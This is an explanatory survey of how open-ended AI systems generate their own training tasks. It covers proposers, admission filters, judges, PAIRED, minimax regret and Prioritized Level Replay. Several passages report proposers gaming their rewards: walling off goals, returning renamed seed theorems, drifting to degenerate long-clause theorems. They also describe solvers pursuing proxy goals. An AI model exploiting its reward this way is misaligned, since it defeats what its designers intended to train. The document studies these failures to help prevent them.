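# Designer control over tasks that open-ended AI systems set for themselves

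## How a system comes to set its own tasks

In most machine learning, people choose the games, exercises or questions that a system learns from. Open-ended learning systems take over part of this work by choosing or writing training tasks for themselves, and they continue to do so as they improve. In some, one program lays out mazes for another to solve. In others, a simulated agent puts a goal into words and then tries to reach it, or a language model writes programming problems together with the code that marks the answers. The tasks shape what the system becomes able to do, so its builders have to find ways to steer tasks that they don't write themselves.

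Nearly all of these systems learn by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The learner has a policy, a rule (now usually a neural network) for picking an action in each situation. It attempts a training task and receives a reward, a number that reflects how well it did. In chess, the reward might be +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. An algorithm then adjusts the policy to make actions that led to high rewards more likely. For a language model, a task consists of a prompt containing an objective and a grader that scores the attempt, as Barber and Denain explain in the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. For example, the objective might be to fix a bug, and the grader might be a set of automatic tests that the repaired program must pass.

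Standard reinforcement learning assumes a single reward function that someone fixed in advance. In *Language and Culture Internalisation for Human-Like Autotelic AI*, Colas, Karch and colleagues (2022) consider this too narrow a picture of learning. Human chess champions can also run, cook and draw a cat, and people invent most of the tasks they take on. If a skill is a goal paired with a policy for reaching it, an agent that keeps acquiring skills needs a way to generate new goals and matching rewards. An agent that generates and pursues its own goals is called autotelic, from the Greek words for "self" and "goal".

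### Why researchers hand over the choice

Good tasks are expensive to make by hand. Barber and Denain gathered answers from 18 people at AI laboratories and at the startups that sell them training tasks. The prices they heard were mostly between $200 and $2,000 per task, though an especially complex software engineering task occasionally reached $20,000. A practice copy of a website costs around $20,000, excluding the tasks, and one interviewee put a faithful copy of a product like Slack at about $300,000. Several people described quality control, rather than money, as the bottleneck, because experts are fairly easy to find but somebody has to manage them and check their work.

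Simulated training environments are also hard to specify by hand. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that must pick objects out of a warehouse bin. The objects can be arranged in many ways, including in stacks. Listing every arrangement that matters may be impractical, and even a developer who knew them all would need a long time to specify how often each should appear in training.

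By 2026, language-model laboratories were also training models to set tasks. The Chinese company DeepSeek, in its technical report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), reports that it trained its model to construct tasks because constructing them by hand took so much effort. It rewarded the model for making the tasks difficult and for making them correct, but says the ability "remains far from perfect". A broader reason is that high-quality human data is running out. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) starts from this shortage and treats self-generated experience as the replacement.

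The other reason is difficulty. A learner gains nothing from a task it always fails or always completes. Common training algorithms for language models have the model attempt the same task several times, then update it towards whatever the successful attempts did that the failed ones did not. If every attempt gets the same score, the algorithm has no difference to learn from. Some of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts before they would use a task, and one suggested dropping it once the success rate reached about 70%.

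The useful tasks are therefore those that are neither too hard nor too easy, and these change as the learner improves, so a fixed list becomes less useful over time. An automatic curriculum, a sequence of training tasks that the system chooses during training, is meant to adjust to the learner's progress. It needs a score for picking the next task. Two common scores are regret, the gap between the best possible result on a task and the learner's actual result, and learnability, an estimate of how much the learner can still gain from the task.

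### One turn of the loop

Building a maze is a simple example of how a system sets its own tasks. In the setting that Dennis and colleagues use, the proposer (the part of the system that chooses or writes the next task) is a neural network that starts with an empty grid. It places the starting square, then the goal, then one block of wall at each further step.

Suppose the designers also install an admission filter, a rule that decides which proposed tasks training may use. Here it could be a short program that searches for a path from start to goal and discards any maze without one. A maze that passes goes to the solver, the agent that attempts proposed tasks and learns from them. The solver sees only the squares near it, so it has to explore. The judge, which decides whether the solver completed the task, can be a line of code that checks whether the solver is on the goal square. Before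 the cycle repeats, training shifts the solver's policy towards the moves that got it to the goal, and the proposer's policy towards the kinds of maze that earned the proposer a reward.

The tasks a proposer sets depend on what it is rewarded for. If it is rewarded whenever the solver fails, it does best by walling off the goal, and Dennis and colleagues show such proposers doing this. The path check would prevent that, but the proposer could still build the most tortuous maze that has a path, which a beginner also fails every time. Placing blocks at random, without a trained proposer, avoids this problem, but random blocks seldom form corridors, so the solver gets little practice on anything like a maze.

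The steps are the same when the system works with text instead of a grid. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes them for a coding task. The proposer writes a short Python program and an input for it. A computer runs the program and records the output. The filter admits the task if the program ran without error and gave the same output twice. The solver then predicts the output, both roles receive rewards, and training updates them together. Here, as in many other cases, the proposer and solver are a single network given two different prompts. Researchers usually call this self-play. Some call the proposer an adversary, teacher, challenger or questioner, and the solver a student or protagonist.

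### Five places where designers still decide

When a system chooses its own tasks, its designers can still change the task space, the proposer's reward or prompt, the admission filter, the judge and the seed examples.

The task space is the set of all tasks the proposer can express. The encoding, the form in which a task is written, determines this set. Dennis and colleagues ask developers for an environment with some features left open, and the proposer fills in only those. If the open features are the positions of the start, the goal and the walls, the proposer can never produce a maze with a locked door, however long it trains. A sentence or a computer program can express far more tasks, but using one gives up most of the protection that comes from limiting the proposer to a few open features, since a sentence can describe almost anything, including tasks that are impossible, unwise or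 impossible to check.

Within that space, the proposer's reward or prompt sets the direction. Most rewards in language-model self-play depend on how often the solver succeeds, which is easy to measure. *CompassPlay* (2026) points out that two equally hard tasks can exercise quite different skills, and that a reward based on difficulty alone cannot distinguish them. Designers who want more than difficulty have to build in their own judgement of what makes a good task, and this can take manual work. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) added a second language model that rates each proposed theorem for relevance and clarity. To refine its prompt, they did a long trial run, read the resulting theorems, noted their flaws and told the rating model to mark down theorems with those flaws.

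Admission filters range from a single rule to a multi-step pipeline. In *Explorer-Zero* (2026), a self-play method for long tasks, the filter discards tasks that are malformed or impossible to verify, and the proposer receives no reward for them. *LongZero* (2026), a method for questions about long documents, filters by difficulty, keeping a question only once the model has answered it both correctly and incorrectly. In *OpenForgeRL* (2026), software agents propose instructions, remove poor and duplicate ones, build a working environment and a checking script for each task, have a separate model try it, and repair the defects before the task enters the training set.

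Pu and colleagues stress the difference between filters and rewards, which are easy to confuse because both seem to penalise bad tasks. The filter determines which tasks the solver trains on, while the reward determines how training responds to the tasks that pass the filter. A low reward for the proposer makes bad tasks rarer later, but it doesn't remove the bad task that the solver is about to practise.

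*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, ranks ways of judging a solver's attempts by reliability. Formal proof checkers come first because they never accept a false proof. Running code against tests comes next. It is dependable but incomplete, because a wrong program can still pass the tests. Learned models that judge attempts rank below that. A judge of this sort, or one whose checking code a model wrote, is a success detector. Signals from inside the solver itself, such as agreement among its own answers, rank last. When most attempts at a question give the same answer and training treats that answer as correct, the answer is a pseudo-label. Methods lower in the ranking cover more kinds of task, but designers know less about whether the resulting rewards are meaningful. All these methods judge whether the solver did the task, and even a perfect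 judge would not show whether the task was worth doing.

Finally, seed examples are the sample tasks that designers show the proposer at the start. Yu and colleagues argue that seeds establish the early task formats, that the proposer extrapolates from those formats, and that the loop then amplifies whatever slant they had. Leaving seeds out doesn't make the proposer neutral. When Yu and colleagues asked several language models for questions without giving examples, each model produced its own mix of topics, which they attribute to its training text. Even in a system that starts from "zero data", with no human-written tasks in its loop, the proposer has been trained on an enormous amount of human writing.

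### Task drift

Task drift occurs when the proposed tasks move away, over the course of training, from what the designers wanted practised. A task that the designers did not expect is not necessarily drift. Dennis and colleagues, for example, automate the design of environments partly to prepare agents for conditions that developers could not foresee, so a surprising maze may be what they wanted. Drift takes three forms, which need different remedies.

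Some drifting tasks are invalid. For example, a maze may have no path to the goal, or a program may print something different each time it runs. In mathematics, *Questioning the Questions* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes generated questions with ambiguous definitions, missing conditions or contradictory assumptions. A proof checker or a path search catches many such faults. A vote among answers may miss them, because a solver will usually produce an answer even to a broken question. If several attempts agree, their answer becomes a pseudo-label for a question that has no right answer.

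Other tasks are valid but repeat earlier ones. Li and colleagues found that proposers repeatedly set the same mathematical problem with new wording, notation or numbers. Penalties for repetition often measure how many words two questions share, so rewording a question avoids them. In a theorem-proving experiment in *CompassPlay*, the proposer saw a seed theorem and received a higher reward when its own theorem would train the solver in the same direction as the seed's proof. It learned to return the seed with the names changed. The copies were all valid theorems, but hardly any gave the solver new practice.

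In the remaining form of failure, the system sets valid, varied tasks that nobody wanted it to practise. Bailey and colleagues saw this when they removed the model that rates theorems. The proposer moved towards statements with very long conclusions made of many clauses joined by "or". It produced plenty of these statements, the solver could prove them, and a computer could confirm the proofs. But the solver made less progress on the theorems the researchers cared about than it did with the rating model in place. Chen and colleagues describe a related failure, frame lock-in, in which a loop is honest, diverse and stable but pursues an objective that is no longer worth pursuing.

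This last form is the hardest to measure. Designers can, at least in principle, detect invalid tasks with some check, and they can find repetition by comparing tasks with each other. But to judge that a valid and novel task is unwanted, they need a standard from outside the loop, such as a set of target problems or a written statement of purpose, and they don't always have one.

### Trained and prompted proposers

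The likelihood of drift depends a good deal on whether the proposer itself learns. A trained proposer has its own reward, and each update makes the tasks that earned it more common. If the reward is an imperfect measure of useful practice, training will tend to favor tasks that score well but provide little useful practice. Both the renamed theorems and the long chains of "or" came from proposers that had become better at earning reward through training. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) hypothesizes that language is especially exposed because questions in ordinary language have no equivalent of the rules that verify what players do in a game. A proposer could then satisfy its reward without understanding why a question is hard.

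A prompted proposer is a model whose weights stay frozen while designers give it instructions and perhaps some examples. It gets no reward, so it can't learn to exploit one. Designers can read its tasks and rewrite the prompt if the tasks are poor. But it doesn't adapt much. When Bailey and colleagues froze their proposer, the solver soon mastered the kinds of theorem it produced and ran short of useful ones. The frozen proposer did worse than the trained one, even though the trained one had drifted into convoluted statements.

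A frozen model can also propose bad tasks. It keeps the tendencies it learned in pretraining, and these can compound if designers feed its earlier proposals back into the prompt as examples. The distinction between frozen and trained proposers is also less clear when the proposer and solver share one network. *CompassPlay* includes a comparison run in which only the solver has a training objective, but the proposals still come from the shared weights, which change with every update to the solver.

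## PAIRED: an adversary that designs mazes

In 2020, Dennis and colleagues introduced a method for training the maze-building proposer described above, and they called the general problem unsupervised environment design. The developer leaves some parameters of the environment open, and each setting of them gives one complete environment, or level. The problem is to find a rule for choosing the next training levels based on the solver's current policy.

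Each PAIRED maze is a 15-by-15 grid of squares with a wall around the edge, which leaves 169 squares to fill. The proposer, or adversary, can place up to 50 blocks, and the solver, or protagonist, sees a 5-by-5 window. The developers gave neither agent a definition of a maze.

### Random and hostile proposers

The simplest rule, called domain randomization, is to draw every parameter at random, regardless of the solver. *PAIRED* (Jaques and Dennis, 2021), a post on Google's research blog, shows a solver trained this way failing in Four Rooms, a simple grid divided by walls into four connected rooms. The solver had encountered too few such walls in training to learn to walk around them.

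A proposer trained to minimise the solver's score tends to wall off the goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens in a maze where a mouse looks for cheese. In most runs, the mouse had no path to the cheese in around 80% of the levels that such a proposer kept for training. About 18% of the randomly generated levels had no path.

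Both rules have counterparts in decision theory for choices where the probability of each outcome is unknown. Domain randomization follows Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, which treats all possibilities as equally likely. The hostile proposer follows Abraham Wald's maximin rule, which picks the option with the best worst case. Dennis and colleagues give small examples in which each rule picks a bad policy. Suppose one policy scores 0 on both of two levels, while another scores 100 on one and −1 on the other. Maximin picks the first policy, which never achieves anything, because its worst score is 0 rather than −1. Now suppose there are five levels. One policy scores 75 on all of them, and five rivals each score 100 on four levels and 0 on the fifth, with each rival failing on a different level. The rivals average 80, so domain randomization favors a policy that fails completely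 on one level over a policy that succeeds on all five.

### Regret and its guarantee

Leonard Savage's minimax regret rule, from 1951, chooses well in both examples. The regret of a policy π on a level θ is

Regret(π, θ) = U(π\*, θ) − U(π, θ)

where U is the expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting slightly less, and π\* is the best possible policy for that level. A minimax regret policy is one whose largest regret over all levels is as small as possible. In the two-level example, the policy that always scores 0 has a regret of 100 on one level, and its rival never has more than 1. In the five-level example, the steady policy's regret is 25 everywhere, and each rival's reaches 100.

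A proposer rewarded for the solver's regret gains nothing from a maze the solver has mastered, or from an unsolvable maze, where even the best possible policy scores 0. The proposer and solver are therefore playing a game with opposed interests. At a Nash equilibrium, where neither could do better by changing only its own policy, the solver has a minimax regret policy, meaning that its worst-case regret across all the mazes the parameters can express is as small as any policy could achieve.

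With the right kind of reward, the guarantee becomes that a solver at equilibrium can solve every solvable level (*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, 2026). For this, Dennis and colleagues require that a single policy succeeds wherever success is possible, and that the gap between the lowest score for a success and the highest score for a failure is wider than the spread of scores among successes or among failures.

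The paper's own maze reward does not meet this condition. The reward is 1 − 0.9 × M/T for reaching the goal, where M is the number of steps taken and T is the limit, and 0 for failing. Successes therefore score from 0.1 to nearly 1, but the slowest success scores only 0.1 more than a failure. In principle, a minimax regret policy could fail some long mazes to save steps on short ones. The guarantee also holds only at equilibrium, which training several agents against each other does not always reach.

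### A second agent in place of the best policy

Regret depends on the best possible score, which nobody knows for a maze the proposer has just built. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) calls exact regret intractable in complex environments for this reason. PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design) estimates regret by training a second maze-runner, the antagonist. Both agents attempt each maze several times, and the proposer's reward is the antagonist's best score minus the solver's average score. Later methods, which the next section covers, mostly estimate regret without an antagonist.

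Four invented mazes show how the estimate works. Their rewards follow the formula above, with a limit of 250 steps and no discounting. Each agent earns the same reward on every attempt at a given maze.

| Maze | Best possible score | Antagonist | Solver | Estimated regret | True regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Easy, 10 steps to the goal | 0.964 | 0.964 | 0.964 | 0 | 0 |
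| Just out of reach, 25 steps | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Long, 100 steps, weak antagonist | 0.64 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.64 |

The proposer gets no reward for the walled-off maze or the easy one. It gets 0.91 for the 25-step maze, which the antagonist can solve and the solver can't. If the antagonist could also solve the 100-step maze, the proposer would get only 0.64 for it, because a longer route lowers the antagonist's score. The proposer therefore does best with the easiest maze that the solver still fails. Once the solver masters that maze, the regret for it falls to zero, and the proposer has to find a slightly harder one. This produces a curriculum without the designers scheduling the difficulty.

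In the last row, neither agent finds the goal. The solver could learn a lot from this maze, but the proposer receives a reward of 0, the same as for a walled-off goal, so training doesn't reinforce building similar mazes.

The equilibrium result for PAIRED therefore also requires the antagonist and the proposer to be jointly playing the best possible response to the solver. Without that condition, Dennis and colleagues can prove only that the solver does at least as well as the antagonist on every level, which guarantees little if the antagonist is weak. The guarantee holds because the solver could always copy the antagonist's policy and have no measured regret.

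### What the proposer built

PAIRED's mazes started with few blocks and short paths, then gained more blocks and longer paths as training went on. The mazes did not become harder under random placement, and the solver did not learn to finish longer ones under a hostile proposer. By the end of training, the mazes that PAIRED's solvers completed had shortest paths of about 15 steps on average.

The researchers then tested the solvers, without further training, on layouts that people had designed. They trained five solvers with each method and gave each one ten attempts per layout. On a layout called Labyrinth, PAIRED's solvers succeeded in 40% of attempts, compared with 10% for solvers trained by a hostile proposer and 0% for those trained on random mazes. On another, called Maze, PAIRED's solvers succeeded in 18% of attempts, compared with 0% for the other two groups.

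The method also worked outside mazes. In one test, a proposer applied extra twisting forces to the joints of a simulated hopping robot. The researchers capped the forces at a tenth of the robot's own strength and gradually raised the cap until it equaled that strength. Once the cap reached that level, the hostile proposer drove the robot's reward to zero for the rest of training. PAIRED's proposer kept the task feasible, and the robots it trained coped better when the researchers changed their mass and friction. Jaques and Dennis also describe a later version that builds practice websites, starting with very few elements per page and working up to many. Agents trained on these sites reached a 75% success rate on standard web-navigation tasks, four times that of the strongest rival curriculum.

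Dennis and colleagues tried replacing the fixed antagonist with the best performer from a population of agents, which should give a better estimate of the top score, but the solvers did worse. The researchers write that the results appear to show that performance suffers when the antagonist and the proposer can no longer coordinate.

### Unstable training

Other researchers found PAIRED hard to train. In *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*, Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023) point out that its proposer must make a long series of placements before it gets any reward, and that the reward depends on two agents that are also changing. In their maze experiments, the proposer often settled on a narrow set of designs early in training. When it could place up to 60 blocks, its mazes became emptier as training went on.

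In a car-racing environment, where the proposer sets 12 points that define a track, the solver fell behind the antagonist early and never recovered. The proposer moved to simple tracks that the antagonist handled easily, but the solver still couldn't drive them after 5 million steps. Regret favoured these tracks because they were the easiest ones the solver failed. The solver's failures kept the estimated regret high, so the proposer had no incentive to set different tracks, even though the solver wasn't learning from these.

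Mediratta and colleagues tried two main remedies. An entropy bonus rewards the proposer and both agents for keeping their choices varied, and behavioral cloning trains the solver to imitate the antagonist. After training with a budget of 25 blocks, the solver was tested on 12 unfamiliar mazes. Unmodified PAIRED solved 24% of attempts on average, and none on the Maze layout. The bonus alone raised the average to 45%, imitation alone lowered it to 18%, and the two together raised it to 59%. Robust Prioritized Level Replay, which selects from random mazes instead of training a proposer, reached 64%.

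The best remedy depended on the task. In mazes with up to 60 blocks, the bonus worked best without imitation. In car racing, the best version had the agents imitate each other, and it clearly beat Robust Prioritized Level Replay. PAIRED can therefore compete with simpler methods, but its designers have to tune the proposer's learning process as well as its reward.

### Regret that training cannot reduce

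In *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) found a problem in the objective itself that better training would not remove. Their example is a T-maze, a corridor that ends in a fork. The goal is at one end of the fork, and the solver can't see which. It scores 1 for choosing correctly and −1 for choosing wrongly, so its best policy is to guess, which averages 0. An agent that knew the answer would score 1, so the solver's regret is 1.0 however long it trains.

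Suppose the proposer can also set ordinary mazes, where the reward, and therefore the regret, is at most 0.9. A regret-maximising proposer then sets only T-mazes, half with the goal on the left and half with it on the right. The solver has nothing more to learn from these, and it rarely or never practises the ordinary mazes, where it could still improve. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation. The solver may already have a minimax regret policy at this point, because the guarantee limits only its worst-case regret, not how well it does on other mazes.

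PAIRED's own estimate looks vulnerable to the same fault. It compares the antagonist's best attempt with the solver's average, so one lucky guess by the antagonist counts as evidence that the T-maze can be solved reliably.

The proposed refinement solves the regret game in rounds. The first round finds a minimax regret policy as usual. The method then fixes the solver's behavior in every situation that can arise on the levels from that round, and the proposer must choose from the remaining levels. The solver learns new behavior only in situations it can tell apart from the earlier ones. This repeats until the proposer has used every level. The original worst-case bound still holds, and the worst regret on the remaining levels can fall from round to round but never rise.

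ReMiDi, an algorithm based on this idea, did much better in tests with a lot of irreducible regret. In one test, the solver had to pull the correct lever out of 64. The proposer could show or hide the answer, and hiding it multiplied the reward by ten. Ordinary regret-based training almost always hid the answer, and its solver failed even when the answer was visible. ReMiDi's solver guessed equally well when the answer was hidden, and always pulled the correct lever when it was visible.

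The researchers built these tests to contain irreducible regret, and they say it has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. In some, one policy can do well on every level. In others, the regret estimates are so rough that the proposer doesn't keep choosing the irreducible cases. The researchers expect the problem to matter more as estimates improve and environments become more complex. ReMiDi also requires determining whether a sequence of observations could have come from an earlier level, which is easy to compute in a small grid but may be impractical elsewhere.

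### Rare levels that expose the wrong goal

A proposer that looks for failures might also correct a solver that has learned the wrong goal. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues a proxy goal that happened to match the intended goal in training. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' main example, the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner of the maze, so a mouse that has learned to go to the corner scores almost as well as one that has learned to go to the cheese.

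Suppose the cheese is not in the corner in one maze in a thousand, and scores run from 0 to 1. A corner-seeking mouse loses at most 0.001 on average, so ordinary training that stops within 0.001 of the best average score may produce such a mouse. A regret-maximising proposer would instead fill training with mazes where the cheese is not in the corner, because the mouse's regret is highest there.

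The researchers proved a guarantee for solvers that can see the whole level. Some policy is then optimal on every level, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A solver within 0.001 of that minimum falls at most 0.001 short of the best score on any mix of levels, including one made entirely of the rare cases. If the solver sees only part of the level, irreducible regret can weaken the guarantee.

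Their experiments used three mouse mazes and varied the share of revealing levels from one in 100,000 to one in ten. They used proposers that stored high-regret levels from a random generator, rather than PAIRED. The more flexible proposer, ACCEL, also made small random edits to the stored levels. When the cheese was usually in the corner, ordinary training on random levels produced mice that sought the corner until about 10% of levels had the cheese elsewhere. Every regret-based method avoided this error at 1%, and some did so at lower shares.

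In another maze, the cheese usually sat on a dish and the proxy goal was to reach the dish. Ordinary training needed about 1% of levels to be revealing. Running it for 1,500 million steps helped a little, but it was still less robust than most regret-based methods after 200 million.

The third maze had keys and chests, and only opening chests earned a reward. Training levels usually had few keys and many chests, so collecting every key was worthwhile. In the revealing levels, keys were plentiful and chests scarce, so a mouse with the proxy goal wasted time on keys it didn't need. ACCEL succeeded when a graph algorithm supplied the exact best score for each level. When it used the mouse's highest score so far instead, it did worse than ordinary training. Mice seldom reached a high score by chance when chests were scarce, so the estimates of the best score and of regret were too low on the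 levels that mattered. A weak antagonist causes the same problem.

### The designer's reward and parameters

The regret formula uses whatever reward the designers specify, even if it is wrong. If their code mistakenly rewarded the mouse for reaching a corner, the best score in the formula would be the best score for reaching corners. The proposer would then get the most reward from mazes where the mouse fails to reach a corner, and training would make the mouse pursue the wrong goal more reliably. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is reliable in the rare levels, but acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in those levels.

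The guarantees also cover only the levels that the parameters can express, and in practice the proposer must be able to find those levels. When the random generator always put the cheese in the corner and ACCEL's edits could not move it, the proposer could not set any revealing levels. Once the researchers allowed edits that moved the cheese, ACCEL trained mice that went to the cheese, even though the generator still always put it in the corner.

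But adding options can also make training worse. When Beukman and colleagues let the proposer blindfold the solver, it did so in almost every training level, because a solver that cannot see has high regret that training cannot remove. Designers face the same choice about which options to allow, on a larger scale, when they replace a short list of parameters with a richer encoding. In *COvolve* (2026), for example, language models generate both the environments and the policies.

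Even the order in which a proposer fills in the parameters can matter. Dennis and colleagues tried a version that went through the grid square by square, choosing whether to place the start, the goal, a block or nothing in each. It could build mazes with any number of blocks, but the average length of the paths that solvers completed fell from about 15 steps to about 2. The researchers suspect that the untrained proposer produced too many impossible mazes, so the agents had nothing to learn from and the proposer got no regret signal. They suggest choosing an encoding in which even random choices can produce a solvable environment.

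## Prioritized Level Replay: scores that stand in for regret

PAIRED trains one neural network to build levels for another to solve, and many of its difficulties come from training the builder. Prioritized Level Replay (PLR) doesn't train a builder. A simple program generates levels at random, the solver plays them, and a formula scores each level by how much the solver might gain from playing it again. The solver then keeps replaying the levels with high scores. The designers write the generator, so they know what kinds of level can appear. But the system chooses which ones the solver practises, and how well it chooses depends on how accurate the scores are.

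### Replaying old levels

*Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) introduced the method for games that build each level from a seed, a number that always produces the same layout. Before each attempt, the algorithm either draws a new level or replays an old one, and afterwards it updates that level's score. Levels with higher scores are more likely to be replayed. In the simplest setting, the level with the second-highest score gets half the weight of the top one, and the level with the third-highest score gets a third of the top one's weight. The algorithm also gives some probability to levels that the solver hasn't played for a long time, because a level's score describes the solver as it was when it last played that level.

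The score uses the solver's value function, which learns to predict how much more reward the solver will collect from its current situation. The 2020 version measured how far these predictions were from the actual results, in either direction. If a level is far too hard, the solver always fails, learns to predict failure, and makes only small errors. On a level it has just begun to solve, results vary and its predictions are often wrong. Large errors should therefore mark the levels at the edge of the solver's ability, so nobody has to grade levels by difficulty.

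PLR significantly improved results on unseen levels in 10 of the 16 video games in the Procgen benchmark. Combined with the previous leading method, it raised test scores more than 76% above those of standard training.

### Learning from less data

Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, showed that a replay method can have the same kind of equilibrium guarantee as PAIRED if it ranks levels by regret and stops training on new random levels. They proved that if some training still uses random levels, the solver's worst-case regret at equilibrium exceeds the minimum by at most twice the range of possible scores, multiplied by the share of training on those levels. When that share is one half, the bound equals the whole range of scores, so it guarantees nothing.

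Their robust version of PLR still has the solver play each new level to score it, but updates the policy only on replayed levels. In a car-racing environment, the robust version's solver learned from half as much data but drove significantly better on 20 copies of Formula 1 tracks. In mazes, both versions beat PAIRED with less than a tenth of its training steps. The robust version's solver learned something close to the right-hand rule of following one wall, which works in many mazes.

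As with PAIRED, the guarantee doesn't ensure that training will reach an equilibrium. In practice, replay methods tend to work best when the solver also trains on some unfiltered levels, according to Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025) in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*.

### Editing the best levels

Random generation becomes less efficient as the solver improves, because few random layouts are both hard and solvable. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduced ACCEL, which adds mutation. After the solver trains on a high-scoring level, the algorithm makes a few random edits to it, such as adding or removing a block. The solver then plays the edited level without learning from it, and the level enters the store only if its score is high enough.

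This assumes that small edits usually cause small changes in regret. The assumption can fail, since one block in a corridor may seal off the goal, but scoring each edited level before storing it should catch most such cases. In the maze experiments, ACCEL started from empty rooms and soon produced mazes with more blocks and longer solutions than the other methods. Its solvers completed nearly all attempts on unfamiliar test mazes, averaged over the middle half of the results, while the next best method, PLR, completed less than 80%.

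### Two estimates of regret

All of this depends on ranking levels by regret, which requires knowing the best possible score on each level. The original PLR score uses prediction errors, which are not regret, so Jiang and colleagues proposed two replacements in their 2021 paper, both of which use the value function, V.

Positive value loss (PVL) starts from the prediction error at each step t:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

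Here rₜ is the reward at that step, sₜ is the solver's situation, and γ is a discount on later rewards. The error is positive when things turn out better than the solver predicted. PVL adds up the errors from each step onwards, giving later ones less weight through a second factor, λ. It replaces negative totals with zero and averages over the T steps of the attempt:

PVL = (1/T) Σₜ max(Aₜ, 0), where Aₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

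PVL measures how much better the solver did than it predicted. That makes it an odd stand-in for regret, which measures a shortfall. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* also calls the two mismatched, but notes that PVL has worked in practice.

Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) compares the prediction with the highest score the solver has ever achieved on the level, Rₘₐₓ:

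MaxMC = (1/T) Σₜ (Rₘₐₓ − V(sₜ))

This is closer to the definition of regret, but it uses the solver's best score so far in place of the best possible score. The solver therefore needs enough attempts to reach a good score.

In *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025), MaxMC gave significantly better results than PVL with both robust PLR and ACCEL, though PVL might have done better with more tuning. Both scores were still in use in November 2026, when *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) described them as the scores that PLR and ACCEL use to approximate regret.

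### What the scores select

In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tested whether these scores find levels that a solver can learn from. They built JaxNav, a simulation in which a wheeled robot must reach a goal without hitting anything. The robot senses only the distances to nearby obstacles, its own speed and the direction of the goal.

They took their best solver trained with PLR and MaxMC, ran it on random levels, and collected 2,500 of them, spread evenly over ten bands of success rate from 0 to 100%. They then ran the solver on these levels again and compared each level's average PVL and MaxMC with its success rate, p, and its learnability, p(1 − p).

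MaxMC did not correlate with learnability and correlated only slightly with success rate. PVL correlated weakly with learnability, but its scores varied so much that levels the solver had already mastered often ranked alongside half-learned ones. The researchers conclude that the scores track success rate instead of regret.

The correlations alone are fairly weak evidence for that conclusion. The levels that the methods stored are stronger evidence. Averaged over training, solvers already succeeded on 84% to 97% of attempts at the levels stored by PLR and ACCEL, and the mean learnability of those levels was only 0.01 or 0.02, out of a possible 0.25. A large unfiltered sample of random levels, measured with a different solver, also averaged 0.01. Most of the stored levels were solvable and would have passed a path check, but the solver had little left to learn from them.

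Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the value function is the cause. A robot that senses so little of its surroundings has trouble predicting how well it will do, and both scores depend on that prediction.

A simple case supports this explanation. Suppose that reaching the goal scores 1 and failing scores 0, that the formulas don't discount (γ = λ = 1), and that the solver's prediction stays the same throughout an attempt. An accurate prediction equals p, the solver's probability of success. MaxMC is then 1 − p for any level the solver has completed at least once, which is the true regret. PVL averages p(1 − p), because a success exceeds the prediction by 1 − p and happens with probability p, while failures count as zero. Both scores would therefore be useful if the solver's predictions were accurate.

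Now compare a mastered level, for which the solver predicts only 0.3, with a half-learned one that it predicts correctly.

| Level | Success rate | Prediction | MaxMC | PVL | True regret | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered, underestimated | 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Half-learned, predicted correctly | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Both scores put the mastered level first, although the solver has nothing more to learn there. More practice would normally correct the prediction. But if an easy level looks the same at the start as many hard ones, the solver can at best predict the average across all of them, and it may keep underestimating the easy one.

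### Sampling for learnability

Rutherford and colleagues propose a replacement, Sampling for Learnability (SFL), which chooses levels by the solver's success rate instead of using the value function. In its default form, SFL pauses training after every 50 updates, runs the current solver on 5,000 random levels, measures its success rate p on each, and keeps the 1,000 levels with the highest p(1 − p). Until the next pause, half of each training batch comes from these levels and half from new random ones.

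The formula multiplies p, the chance of a success to learn from, by 1 − p, the room for improvement. For a solvable level where success scores 1, it compares with true regret as follows.

| Success rate p | Learnability p(1 − p) | True regret 1 − p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

Learnability scores are the same for levels with success rates of 10% and 90%, while regret is nine times higher for the harder level. Learnability is also zero for a solvable level that the solver has never completed. PAIRED has the same problem when its antagonist is too weak to complete the level.

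Researchers had usually tested solvers on a few hand-drawn layouts, which Rutherford and colleagues considered arbitrary and a poor test of whether a solver copes with its worst cases. They instead sampled 10,000 random solvable levels, ran each solver ten times on every level, and picked out the small percentage where it did worst. Some of those levels would have been among the worst only through bad luck, so they ran the solver on them again and reported the new success rate.

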